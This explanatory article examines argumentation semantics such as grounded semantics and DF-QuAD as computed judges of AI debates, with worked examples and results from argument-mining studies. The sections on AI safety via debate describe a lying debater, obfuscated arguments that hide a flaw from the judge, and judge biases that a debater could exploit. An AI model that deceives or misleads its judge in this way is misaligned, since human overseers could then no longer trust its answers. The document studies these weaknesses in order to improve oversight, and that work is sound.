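# Formal argumentation semantics as judges of debates between AI systems

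## AI debate, argument graphs and the rules that evaluate them

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks the winner. Its inventors meant it as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The judge may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that reads the debate and states the winner directly. Some researchers propose replacing the judge with a calculation. They turn the debate into an argument graph, where each argument is a node and arrows show which arguments attack or support others. They then evaluate the graph with an argumentation semantics, a fixed rule that returns either the arguments to accept or a number for the strength of each. The root claim is the argument that states the disputed answer, and its status or strength determines the winner, which is called the computed verdict.

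The basic framework for such rules dates from 1995, more than twenty years before AI debate, and comes from research on how to draw conclusions from incomplete or contradictory information.

### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit on human feedback. People can teach a system a task by demonstrating it, and they can often rate attempts at tasks they cannot do themselves, but some attempts are too complicated to rate. A second system could point out flaws in the first one's work, though a person may be unable to tell whether those flaws are real, and the criticism may itself be flawed. In a debate, the systems continue this exchange until they reach something a person can check.

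In the simplest version, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent learns to raise its own chance of winning. Debate is a way to train the agents. According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), they receive rewards based on a human judge's verdict and may learn to be honest if the set-up favours honesty. Once training is over, developers can stop the game after the opening answers. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues originally also proposed training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates.

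*AI safety via debate* gives the example of two agents debating where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The possible points and counterpoints form an enormous tree, and a debate follows a single path down it, on the theory that strong players will have picked the best available move at each turn. Under the paper's rules, an agent loses if it switches its answer to Hawaii halfway through, or if its opponent exposes a flaw in any one of its arguments.

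The proposal rests on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question, but they give a mathematical reason to take it seriously. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of its input size. On its own, such an algorithm can check any answer that comes with a short proof, which covers the problems in the class NP. When it judges a long enough debate between perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is far larger.

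For example, suppose Alice claims to know how many primes there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. Alice must also state the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too. Bob picks a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after a manageable number of rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. The method works only if Bob can always tell which half is wrong. It fails for obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments with so many steps that neither debater can locate the flaw.

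The paper's one machine-learning experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two agents saw the whole image, while the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise digits from a handful of random pixels. One agent named the true digit, the other named a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels, six in all. From six random pixels, the classifier picked the right digit 59.4% of the time; when the agents chose the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the games. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. When the liar did not have to commit and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, the honest agent won 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. The liar could also mislead the judge only by choosing which real pixels to reveal, whereas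 a liar using words can make false statements.

Debates in natural language have given uneven results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve accuracy. Weaker language models acting as judges did not benefit in the same way as people. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although the fall was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

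In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found a possible reason for such differences. They gave weaker model judges programming and logic problems, a stronger model's solution, and a critic's assessment of it. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's speech as if it were testimony. The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

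*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argued most persuasively for positions they believed. This is evidence that lying puts a debater at a disadvantage, though the disadvantage may be too small for a weaker judge to notice.

### Arguments that attack one another

A person or a model judging a debate picks the winner by a process that is hard to specify. Formal argumentation replaces that process with a definition. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to a set of arguments and a relation that records which argument attacks which. The framework leaves out what an argument states, how good its evidence is and who put it forward, so whether an argument is accepted depends only on which arguments attack which.

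A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks a member. A set S defends an argument A if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker. An argument without attackers needs no help, so every set defends it, even the empty one. The characteristic function F takes a set of arguments and returns everything that the set defends:

F(S) = { A : S defends A }

The grounded extension is the smallest set that F returns unchanged. In a finite graph, one finds it by starting with the empty set and applying F repeatedly until nothing new appears. The first round collects the arguments without attackers, and each later round adds whatever the collected arguments defend.

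The vacation debate contains a chain of three arguments: Bob's answer, Bali (A); Alice's objection that the passport will not arrive in time (B); and Bob's reply about expedited service (C). C attacks B, and B attacks A.

F(∅) = { C }

F({ C }) = { A, C }

F({ A, C }) = { A, C }

Nothing attacks C, so C enters in the first round. B attacks A, but C defends A by attacking B, so A enters in the second. B never enters, because nothing attacks C and so nothing can defend B against it. The third round changes nothing, so the grounded extension is { A, C }. Grounded semantics rejects B because C, an accepted argument, attacks it. A is the root claim, so Bob wins.

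The outcome is different when two arguments attack each other, as in Dung's example of the Nixon diamond. One argument is that Nixon was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist. Both arguments have an attacker, so F(∅) = ∅ and the procedure stops with nothing accepted. Grounded semantics doesn't reject either argument, because no accepted argument attacks them, so both remain undecided. Each argument does defend itself by attacking its attacker, but the procedure accepts an attacked argument only if arguments it has already accepted defend it.

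A third argument can break such a tie. Dung's paper opens with an argument between two people whose countries are at war. The first blames the second's government for blocking negotiations by refusing to recognise his own, and the second makes the same charge in return. The first then adds that the second's government is a terrorist government, which would justify withholding recognition. Nothing attacks this last argument, so it is accepted in the first round. It defends the opening charge, which is therefore accepted in the second. Dung took the principle from an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best."

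Dung also defined less cautious semantics. A preferred extension is a conflict-free set that defends all its members and is not contained in a larger set of this kind. Every graph has at least one, and the Nixon diamond has two, one for each side. A stable extension must also attack every argument outside it, and some graphs have none, such as a lone argument that attacks itself. Every graph has exactly one grounded extension, which makes grounded semantics attractive to anyone who needs a single verdict.

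Dung's saying holds literally for the debates that Irving and colleagues had in mind, which is a flaw in a method of judging them. These debates follow a single path, in which each statement attacks the one before. The grounded extension of such a chain contains the last statement and every second statement before it, all made by the same speaker, so whoever speaks last wins. A nonsensical objection in the final turn counts as much as a decisive one, unless the person or program that builds the graph leaves it out, because the graph cannot record that one argument is better than another.

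### Arguments with strengths

A gradual semantics represents differences in strength between arguments by giving each one a number instead of labelling it accepted or rejected. The usual setting is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. It consists of a set of arguments, an attack relation and a support relation that do not overlap, and a base strength between 0 and 1 for every argument. The base strength is an argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account, and the final strength is its strength afterwards. An attacker contributes its own final strength, which depends in turn on the arguments for and against it. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) states that a weak rebuttal should count less than a strong one.

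DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) is one of the best-known gradual semantics. Rago, Toni and colleagues (2016) designed it in *Discontinuity-free decision support with quantitative argumentation debates* to help people compare options in messy decisions and to remove the discontinuities that an earlier method could produce. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) used it with language models in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. In their system, a model writes arguments for and against a claim and rates each one, and DF-QuAD computes the claim's strength.

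The calculation has two steps. In the form that Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) use in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, the first step combines everything that bears on an argument into one number, g:

g = (product of 1 − strength over all attackers) − (product of 1 − strength over all supporters)

The strengths here are final strengths, and a product over no arguments equals 1. The second step moves the base strength up or down:

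final strength = base + (1 − base) × g, if g is positive

final strength = base + base × g, if g is negative

If g is zero, the base strength stands, as it does for any argument without attackers or supporters.

The attackers' product has a plus sign in the first formula, but a strong attacker still lowers g because it makes 1 − strength small, which shrinks that product. A strong supporter shrinks the second product, which is subtracted, and so raises g. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, combine the strengths in a group pair by pair, so that v and w together make v + w − v × w. Two attackers of strength 0.5 thus have the same force as one of 0.75, and each further attacker of strength 0.5 adds less than the one before. The second formula uses g as a fraction. A g of 0.2 moves the strength a fifth of the way from the base strength to 1, and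 a g of −0.2 reduces the base strength by a fifth, so the result always stays between 0 and 1.

In the Bali example, with invented numbers, the root claim has a base strength of 0.5. Its one supporter, that Bali is warmer, has a strength of 0.8, and its one attacker, the passport problem, has a strength of 0.6.

g = (1 − 0.6) − (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2

final strength = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.2 = 0.6

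If the attacker had 0.8 and the supporter 0.6, g would be −0.2 and the claim's final strength would be 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4. Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true when its final strength is above 0.5, so by their rule the swap would change the winner.

Now Bob adds that expedited service takes two weeks, an argument of strength 0.5 that attacks the passport problem. For the passport problem, g = (1 − 0.5) − 1 = −0.5, and its strength falls from 0.6 to 0.3. For the root claim, g becomes 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, and its final strength rises to 0.75. If Bob's argument had a strength of only 0.1, the passport problem would have kept a strength of 0.54 and the root claim would have ended at 0.63. Speaking last still helps, but how much it helps depends on the strength of the speaker's argument.

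DF-QuAD in its standard form needs a graph without cycles, because it calculates from the outermost arguments inwards to the root. It therefore cannot evaluate a pair of arguments that attack each other, which grounded semantics leaves undecided. On a graph without cycles, its running time grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

Other gradual semantics can give different results for the same graph. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) considers an argument of base strength 1 with a single attacker, also of strength 1. DF-QuAD reduces the argument's strength to 0. Quadratic energy semantics, which adds strengths where DF-QuAD multiplies, gives 0.5, and two other rules leave it at 1. The paper also describes an oddity of DF-QuAD. Once an argument has an attacker and a supporter that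 both have strength 1, both products are zero, so the argument keeps its base strength however many arguments either side adds.

Alfano and colleagues also give a less extreme example, a debate about AI and jobs. The root claim starts at 0.5 and has one attacker of 0.9 and two supporters of 0.1 and 0.2. It ends at 0.19 under DF-QuAD, 0.37 under quadratic energy and 0.41 under a rule based on the exponential function, so it loses under all three. The paper prints 0.62 for a fourth rule, which would make the claim win, but the formula it gives for that rule yields 0.35.

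### The case for a computed judge

The 2018 paper by Irving and colleagues already gave an example of a debate judged by rules. AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. One copy proposes a move, another answers it, and they continue until the end of the game, when the rules of Go determine the winner. A novice who could not assess a single move can still count the score. An argumentation semantics similarly provides rules for evaluating arguments that anyone can apply, and eloquence has no direct effect on the result.

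Weaknesses in both human and model judges give reason to want formal rules for evaluating debates. *AI safety via debate* lists belief bias as a concern for human judges, meaning the tendency to assess an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other's refutation may depend on premises that the judge will not accept. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges favour longer texts and texts in certain positions. *GRASP* (Misra, Orvieto and colleagues, 2026) reports that different models often disagree when each gives an overall verdict on the same debate.

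A fixed semantics such as DF-QuAD always gives the same result for the same graph, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Every step can also be inspected. A model judge's explanation of its verdict is not guaranteed to match the process that produced it, but a computed verdict follows directly from the graph and the arithmetic, which users can check. Someone who doubts that Bali deserves 0.75 can see that the figure depends on the 0.5 for expedited service, change that number and recompute. Freedman and colleagues found their system only about as accurate as simpler ways of asking a model. They regard its main attraction as letting users find an argument they dispute and correct it, with a predictable effect on the outcome.

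The comparison with Go is limited, however, because the rules of Go define winning but no semantics defines truth. Misra and colleagues, who propose a rule of their own, state that it measures how well an argument withstands the attacks in the graph, not whether it is factually accurate. Such a rule cannot take account of an objection that neither debater raised. The judge in the prime-counting debate also tests the last number, which a semantics cannot do. A semantics takes the arrows and base strengths as given, and in recent systems a language model usually supplies them by reading the debate. Consistency is therefore guaranteed only once the graph exists, and if two models draw different graphs from the same transcript, the same rule can return different winners.

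## From a debate transcript to a computed winner

Han and colleagues describe four stages that existing systems share in turning a text into a decision. A system first builds the graph by forming arguments and deciding which of them attack or support others. It then assesses the arguments, usually by giving each a strength. Third, it applies an argumentation semantics, and fourth, it turns the output into a decision. Only the third stage is always a fixed calculation. A language model often carries out part or all of the other three.

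An invented debate illustrates each stage. Two AI systems, Pro and Con, disagree about a patch, a small change meant to stop a program from crashing.

| Argument | Side | Content | Base strength | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Pro | The patch fixes the crash | 0.5 | Root claim |
| a1 | Con | Empty input still crashes it | 0.8 | Attacks C |
| a2 | Pro | The parser rejects empty input earlier | 0.9 | Attacks a1 |
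| a3 | Con | The test suite was not run | 0.2 | Attacks C |
| s1 | Pro | The patch adds the missing bounds check | 0.7 | Supports C |

The parser is the part of the program that reads the input, and a bounds check stops a program from reading past the end of its data. Pro never answers a3.

### Building the graph

The last column of the table is easy to fill in if the debaters label their own moves. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has several copies of a language model discuss a question as experts. Each expert proposes an answer, and each distinct answer becomes the root of its own tree. All the experts then say whether they agree with an answer and why. The program records a reason as a support if the expert agrees and as an attack if not. Other experts review each reason in the same way, and its author can reply to their attacks.

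With this method, no model has to read a transcript and guess the target of each statement. However, the label follows from the expert's overall stance, so an irrelevant reason still enters the graph as an attack if the expert who gave it disagrees with the answer. The method also still relies on some automatic judgement, because the program uses a small language model to measure how similar statements are and drops those that closely resemble others.

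Most debates have no labels, so a model must extract the graph by argument mining. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to mark the passages that contain arguments and another to compare each argument with every earlier one. The second model assigns each pair probabilities of attack, support and no relation. If attack or support is more likely than the other two combined, the program draws an arrow weighted by the difference. A probability of 0.7 for attack, for example, gives an attack of weight 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Arrows run only from later arguments to earlier ones, so the graph has no cycles and DF-QuAD can evaluate it.

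Alfano and colleagues call this a simple heuristic, not a final solution. They compared it with asking the model for the relations directly, using ten debates they had written themselves. With direct prompting, 17.75% of all attacks were between two statements by the same speaker, compared with 7.17% when using the probabilities. In a debate about a carbon tax, direct prompting labelled one speaker's point about costs to households as an attack on his own remark about economic hardship. Misra and colleagues ask a model to score every ordered pair of arguments, which means 380 judgements for a debate with 20 arguments.

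A model can also write the arguments itself, as in the system of Freedman and colleagues. In the larger version, the program requests one argument for the claim and one against it, then does the same for each of these arguments, which gives seven nodes including the claim. Each request specifies whether the argument should support or attack, so nobody has to infer that relation afterwards. The model may decline to supply an argument if it finds none convincing.

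Han and colleagues' Qnt-Arg method takes a similar approach to real debates. A model reads the transcript and writes new arguments from each speaker's point of view, adding any reasons it has from its own knowledge. The resulting graph can therefore contain points that no speaker made. This may help in finding the right answer, but it is a drawback when judging which debater argued better.

People can also draw the graph, but it takes considerable labour. *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks* (Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes, 2022) used 29 Catalan-language debates from a university tournament. Annotators had divided them into 7,810 short units, about 270 per debate, and marked how the units were related. The researchers merged units that formed one line of reasoning into a single argument and turned the conflicts between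 units into attacks.

Even careful annotators might disagree about whether a3 attacks C or is unrelated to it. Not running the tests removes one reason to be confident that the patch works, but it doesn't make the patch fail.

### Giving the arguments strengths

The simplest way to set the base strengths for a gradual semantics is to make them all equal. Sanayei and colleagues used existing graphs of debates, including the jury's deliberations in the play *Twelve Angry Men*. The graphs had no base strengths, so the researchers gave every argument a strength of 0.5. This avoids having a model rate the arguments, but it gives a decisive objection the same base strength as a trivial one.

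The usual alternative is to ask a model, as Freedman and colleagues do, for a number between 0% and 100% that reflects both whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes its target. A single number can hide the reason for a low score. The 0.2 for a3 might mean that the tests probably were run, or that they weren't, but this hardly matters. Qnt-Arg uses two numbers, one for the argument and one for the arrow, and multiplies them when computing the argument's effect on its target. An argument of strength 0.8 on an arrow of weight 0.25 counts as 0.2, and a user can see which of the two judgements to dispute.

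Alfano and colleagues found that models tend to give nearly the same score to everything they are asked to rate. In the carbon tax debate, the seven arguments had an average score of 0.83 with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The researchers therefore adjusted each score according to how predictable the argument's wording was, given the text before it. The score for a speaker's remark that nobody could ignore the economic reality for the people of Birmingham fell from 0.9 to 0.40, while the score for a statement that the tax revenue could pay for renewable energy rose from 0.8 to 1. The standard deviation grew to 0.2.

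The researchers consider these scores more meaningful, but a wider spread does not make them more accurate. Predictable wording is weak evidence that an argument is good, because a familiar falsehood can be easier to predict than a surprising fact.

The root claim also needs a base strength. This can be a neutral 0.5, as in the patch debate. Qnt-Arg instead has a model read the whole debate and estimate the probability that the claim is true, then uses that estimate as the base strength. This brings a model judge back into the procedure, because the semantics starts from the model's verdict and revises it.

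One test case was a public debate about accepting performance-enhancing drugs in sport, where the task was to predict whether the side in favour would gain more audience support. The model's initial estimate was 0.385, which meant no. The arguments raised it to 0.526, which meant yes, the correct answer. When Han and colleagues set the weights of two rebuttals' arrows to zero, the result was 0.492, which changed the answer back to no.

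### Two verdicts on the same debate

With the graph and the strengths in place, the third stage is arithmetic. Grounded semantics uses only the attacks:

F(∅) = { a2, a3, s1 }

F({ a2, a3, s1 }) = { a2, a3, s1 }

Nothing attacks a2, a3 or s1, so all three enter the set in the first round. The set defends C against a1, because a2 attacks a1, but not against a3. Grounded semantics therefore rejects C, because the accepted argument a3 attacks it, and Con wins.

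DF-QuAD starts with a1, whose only attacker is a2:

g = (1 − 0.9) − 1 = −0.9

final strength of a1 = 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = 0.08

It then combines a1, a3 and s1 to evaluate the root claim:

g = (1 − 0.08) × (1 − 0.2) − (1 − 0.7) = 0.736 − 0.3 = 0.436

final strength of C = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.436 = 0.718

At a threshold of 0.5, Pro wins.

Both calculations are correct. They give different results because the two rules set different conditions for winning a debate. Under grounded semantics, one unanswered objection defeats a claim, however weak the objection and however strong the support. DF-QuAD weighs the objection against the support, and an objection of strength 0.2 is too weak to outweigh the bounds check. The objection would need a strength of about 0.67 to lower C to 0.5.

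Choosing a semantics therefore means choosing a rule for judging the debate, and the transcript doesn't determine which rule is right. An engineer approving pacemaker software might want any open objection to block the patch, whereas someone who only wants to know whether the patch probably works would rather weigh the arguments. Whether silence should count as a concession is a question about the burden of proof.

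It would be wrong to conclude that grounded semantics is simply the stricter of the two. Small changes to the debate alter the verdicts in different ways:

| Change to the patch debate | Grounded semantics | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | C rejected, Con wins | 0.718, Pro wins |
| No a3 | C accepted, Pro wins | 0.81, Pro wins |
| No s1 | C rejected, Con wins | 0.368, Con wins |
| Neither a3 nor s1 | C accepted, Pro wins | 0.46, Con wins |
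| All base strengths 0.5 | C rejected, Con wins | 0.438, Con wins |
| C starts at 0.1 | C rejected, Con wins | 0.492, Con wins |

In the fourth row, the two rules disagree in the opposite direction. The only objection left is the one about empty input, which Pro has answered. Grounded semantics treats that objection as defeated and accepts the claim. DF-QuAD still gives the objection a strength of 0.08, which is enough to lower the claim below 0.5 because nothing supports the claim any longer.

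The second row shows that the winner under grounded semantics changes if whoever builds the graph doubts that a3 is an attack and leaves it out. The last two rows show how much DF-QuAD depends on the base strengths. Pro loses if every argument has a base strength of 0.5, and also if a model that has read the debate concludes that the patch fails and gives C a base strength of 0.1.

Quadratic energy, another gradual semantics, would have made the debate much closer. It leaves a1 with a strength of 0.442, because an attack of 0.9 reduces strength less under that rule. C ends at 0.502, so Pro wins by 0.002.

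Strengths can also change the result under grounded semantics if a system uses them to decide the direction of attacks. In Qlt-Arg, a second method from Han and colleagues, a model rates how credible each piece of evidence is. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and a tie produces no attack. The method applies this rule only to evidence and keeps the disputed answer out of the graph. If one applied the rule to the patch debate anyway, C at 0.5 would attack a3 at 0.2 instead of a3 attacking C, and grounded semantics would accept C.

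### From the result to a winner

A decision rule has to turn a strength or a set of accepted arguments into a winner. For a single claim, the rule is usually a threshold. Freedman and colleagues require a strength above 0.5, while Han and colleagues also accept exactly 0.5. A claim that starts at 0.5 and receives no arguments is therefore false under the first rule and true under the second. With several competing answers, as in ARGORA, the strongest root wins. If grounded semantics leaves a claim undecided, the decision rule must name a winner or allow a draw.

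One rule that Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues tried was counting the accepted arguments on each side, which predicted the tournament juries' decisions about as well as guessing. Such a count would give the patch debate to Pro by two to one, because grounded semantics accepts a2 and s1 for Pro and only a3 for Con. Pro would win even though the same semantics rejects the claim Pro was defending.

In other systems, the output of the semantics is only advisory. Qlt-Arg gives a language model all the evidence, its credibility ratings and a list of the pieces that grounded semantics accepted, and the model then produces the answer. One test asked whether a very hot pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the article beneath it attributed the tear to vomiting. The article was rated 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the article attacked the headline. The language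 model answered yes when it was given only the evidence, but correctly answered no when it was also given the ratings and the list of accepted evidence.

The model was not required to follow the semantics, so it could still have treated the headline as true. Grounded semantics also often ruled out none of the evidence. It accepted all ten passages retrieved for a question in 73.11% to 93.50% of cases, depending on the dataset.

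Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues divided the work in a similar way. Their main method used a semantics to select sets of compatible arguments, then a trained neural network to pick the winner from the text of those arguments.

ARGORA computes a winner but allows a model judge to overturn it. The judge sees the proposed answers and a shortened transcript, but not the graph or its scores. If the judge prefers a different answer and its confidence sufficiently exceeds the graph's, the program looks for a single arrow whose removal would make the graph agree with the judge. The program adopts the judge's answer if the gain in agreement outweighs the change in the other strengths. This step changed accuracy under DF-QuAD by at most half a percentage point on seven test sets, and it made no difference on four of them.

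If a model makes the final decision, the procedure is no longer as consistent or as easy to inspect as a fixed rule. In Han and colleagues' debate tests, it was also less accurate. A model that received the finished graph and scores was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for the calculation.

### When one of the debaters is a person

Two AI systems can follow instructions to label every move, but a person arguing with an AI will usually write without labels. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) describes an AI debate partner that answers a user's ordinary-language claim with a counter-argument of at most 60 words, based on retrieved evidence. A language model then scores each reply from 0 to 1 on quantity, quality, manner and relation. It judges the replies individually, without a graph of how the two sides' arguments bear on one another.

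A computed verdict would need such a graph. The AI could state which argument each of its replies attacks, but software would have to work this out from what the person writes. Suppose Pro in the patch debate is a person who writes, "Empty input never gets that far, and they've finally put the bounds check in." The software would have to split this sentence into a2 and s1, then record a2 as an attack on Con's objection and s1 as a support for the root claim.

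Under DF-QuAD, the person would lose the debate if the software made a mistake in either half. If the software misses a2, the objection about empty input keeps its full strength of 0.8 and C ends at 0.43. If it misses s1, C ends at 0.368. Con's arguments don't face this risk because they are already labelled.

The method of Alfano and colleagues could supply the person's half, since it works on raw text and accounts for who is speaking. Running it on both sides and ignoring the AI's labels would at least expose both debaters to the same kind of error, though it might still work better on a language model's tidy prose than on a person's. The software could also show the person the extracted arguments before computing the verdict, so that they can add any it missed and correct any it misread.

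## How accurately attack and support can be read from debate text

An argumentation semantics takes the attack and support relations between arguments as given, so how far to trust its verdict depends on how accurately software can identify those relations from the text. This requires identifying both which side a statement takes and which particular statement it answers. Language models identify the side fairly well when that is their only task, but they do much worse when they have to find the statement being answered.

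### The steps of argument mining

Alfano and colleagues divide argument mining into four steps. A program first cuts the text into units. It then gives each unit a role, such as claim (a position) or premise (a reason for or against one), and sets aside units that contain no argument, such as procedural remarks. Next it identifies which pairs of units are related, and finally whether one unit in each related pair attacks or supports the other. Many systems combine the last two steps by labelling each pair as attack, support or neither.

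The program must also decide which way each arrow points. Baba and Chudziak (2026), in *From Argument Components to Graphs*, treat the two directions as separate questions, so a model can label A as attacking B without labelling B as attacking A. Debates allow a simpler rule, adopted by Alfano and colleagues, that arrows run only from later arguments to earlier ones. Cunningham, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation*, apply this rule to speeches in the European Parliament. The rule fails when a speaker answers an objection before anyone raises it. If Pro in the patch debate had opened by explaining that the parser rejects empty input, the rule would forbid an arrow from that remark to Con's later objection, and the objection would look unanswered.

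Some attacks target the step from a premise to a conclusion. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. "The lawn isn't wet" attacks the premise, while an undercut such as "The sprinkler ran overnight" accepts the premise but denies that it shows rain. The paper's system represents the step as a node, which the undercut can then attack. The graphs described so far have no such node, so a program building them has to record the sprinkler statement as an attack on either the premise or the conclusion.

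### Unrelated and distant arguments

Most pairs of arguments in a debate are unrelated. In the graphs of *Twelve Angry Men* that Sanayei and colleagues used, the three acts have 39, 33 and 11 arguments. There are 1,324 possible pairs within the acts, but only 80 arrows. A program that wrongly found a relation in 5% of the unrelated pairs would add about 62 false arrows to the 80 real ones.

Unrelated arguments can also look related, because debaters discuss the same subject from opposite sides. In the patch debate, Con's point that nobody ran the test suite and Pro's point about the parser both concern whether the patch works, and they support opposite conclusions, but neither is a reply to the other. Unstated premises make it even harder to tell whether two arguments are related. Baba and Chudziak warn that language models confidently output links that the text does not contain.

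*A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) tested models with and without a "no argument" option. On Args.me, a collection of arguments from debate websites, GPT-5.2 only had to classify each argument as for or against a thesis, and it was right 91.9% of the time. On UKP, a collection of sentences about eight controversial topics, it could also answer that a sentence contained no argument, and its accuracy was 78.0%. The collections differ in other ways, so the extra option may not explain the whole gap.

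Attack and support are harder to identify between statements that are far apart. In student essays, most relations hold between statements in the same paragraph, so Baba and Chudziak compared only those. Even then, two-thirds of the pairs were unrelated. In a debate, a speaker may answer an objection several turns later, and a program that compares only neighbouring statements would miss the link. Pirozelli and colleagues observe that models often lose track of structure in long texts. Their system therefore starts from the main conclusion, uses a model to find the statements that bear directly on it, and then repeats the search for each of those statements.

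### Scores from 2026

Researchers usually report precision, the share of a program's answers that are right, and recall, the share of the right answers that it finds. F1 combines the two into one number between 0 and 1 and is low if either is low. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the program gets right.

In *Swiss4Arg*, a harder test than most, Conrad, Rezkellah and colleagues (2026) asked models to name both the relation and its target, for example "supports claim 4". They used the brochures that the Swiss government sends to voters, in four languages. The table compares their results with the others.

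| Study | Text | Choice | Class balance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pietroń and colleagues | Debate websites | For or against a thesis | 63% for | GPT-5.2: 91.9% accuracy |
| Pietroń and colleagues | Sentences on eight topics | For, against or no argument | 56% no argument | GPT-5.2: 78.0% accuracy |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 481 pairs from the European Parliament | Attack, support or neither | Not stated | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74% accuracy |
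| Baba and Chudziak | 2,407 pairs from student essays | Attack, support or neither, in each direction | Two-thirds neither, 42 attacks | Gemini 2.5 models: F1 of 0.43 for attack, 0.63 for support, 0.70 for neither |
| Conrad and colleagues | Swiss voting brochures | Relation and exact target | 2,196 supports, 386 attacks | GPT-5.4: 43% exact; SwissBERT: 49% exact |

SwissBERT is a much smaller model that the researchers trained on other brochures from the same collection. The percentages for the brochures cover only passages whose role (claim or premise) the model identified correctly. Across all argumentative passages, GPT-5.4 got both the role and the link right for about a quarter, and SwissBERT for about 42%. In the tests on essays, parliamentary speeches and brochures, the models also received text already divided into units, so the scores don't count mistakes in dividing it.

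Attacks are rare in the essays and harder for models to identify than supports. RoBERTa-large, an older model that Baba and Chudziak trained on the essays, had the highest F1 weighted by class size, 0.72, but its F1 for attacks was only 0.17, and it had just 160 examples of attacks to learn from. A model with a good overall score can therefore still be poor at identifying attacks, which matter most to a computed judge because grounded semantics uses only attacks. The test included only 42 attacks, so a few different answers would change the attack score noticeably.

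People often disagree about the labels too. Cunningham and colleagues had two coders with expertise in EU politics label each pair, and a third settled any disagreements. The first two agreed on 76.6% of pairs. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's 74% is its agreement with the final label, while the 76.6% is two coders' agreement with each other, so the similar figures don't show that the model reads debates about as well as an expert. If the third coder always sided with one of the first two, an average coder matched the final label about 88% of the time, partly because the coder's own vote helped to determine it. The model is probably still behind the experts, but some of its errors are on pairs where they disagreed and the label could easily have been different.

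The twelve people who annotated the Swiss brochures were unanimous on 67.0% of the relations, even though the brochures print the arguments for and against in separate sections. Many pairs of arguments may have no single correct relation, in which case a program with a perfect score would have learned the conventions of one panel of annotators.

### New kinds of text

A program trained on essays or brochures may fail on debates. *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining* (Feger, Boland and Dietze, 2025) tested four small language models on a simple task, telling sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't. It trained the models on one of 17 collections of English sentences at a time and tested them on all the others. When the training and test sentences came from the same collection, the best F1 scores averaged 0.79. When they came from different collections, 97% of the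 scores were below that average, 62% were below 0.65, and 8% were below 0.5, roughly what a coin toss would achieve.

The researchers then deleted punctuation and words such as "because", "against" and "therefore", which removed about half of each sentence. These words often show how a sentence's reasoning works, but three of the four models did almost as well without them in the transfer tests. The remaining words mostly conveyed the topic. The paper's full title states that the models "learn datasets, not arguments". The fourth model, which had extra training meant to help it recognise arguments on new topics, transferred better, but its performance fell more when the words were deleted.

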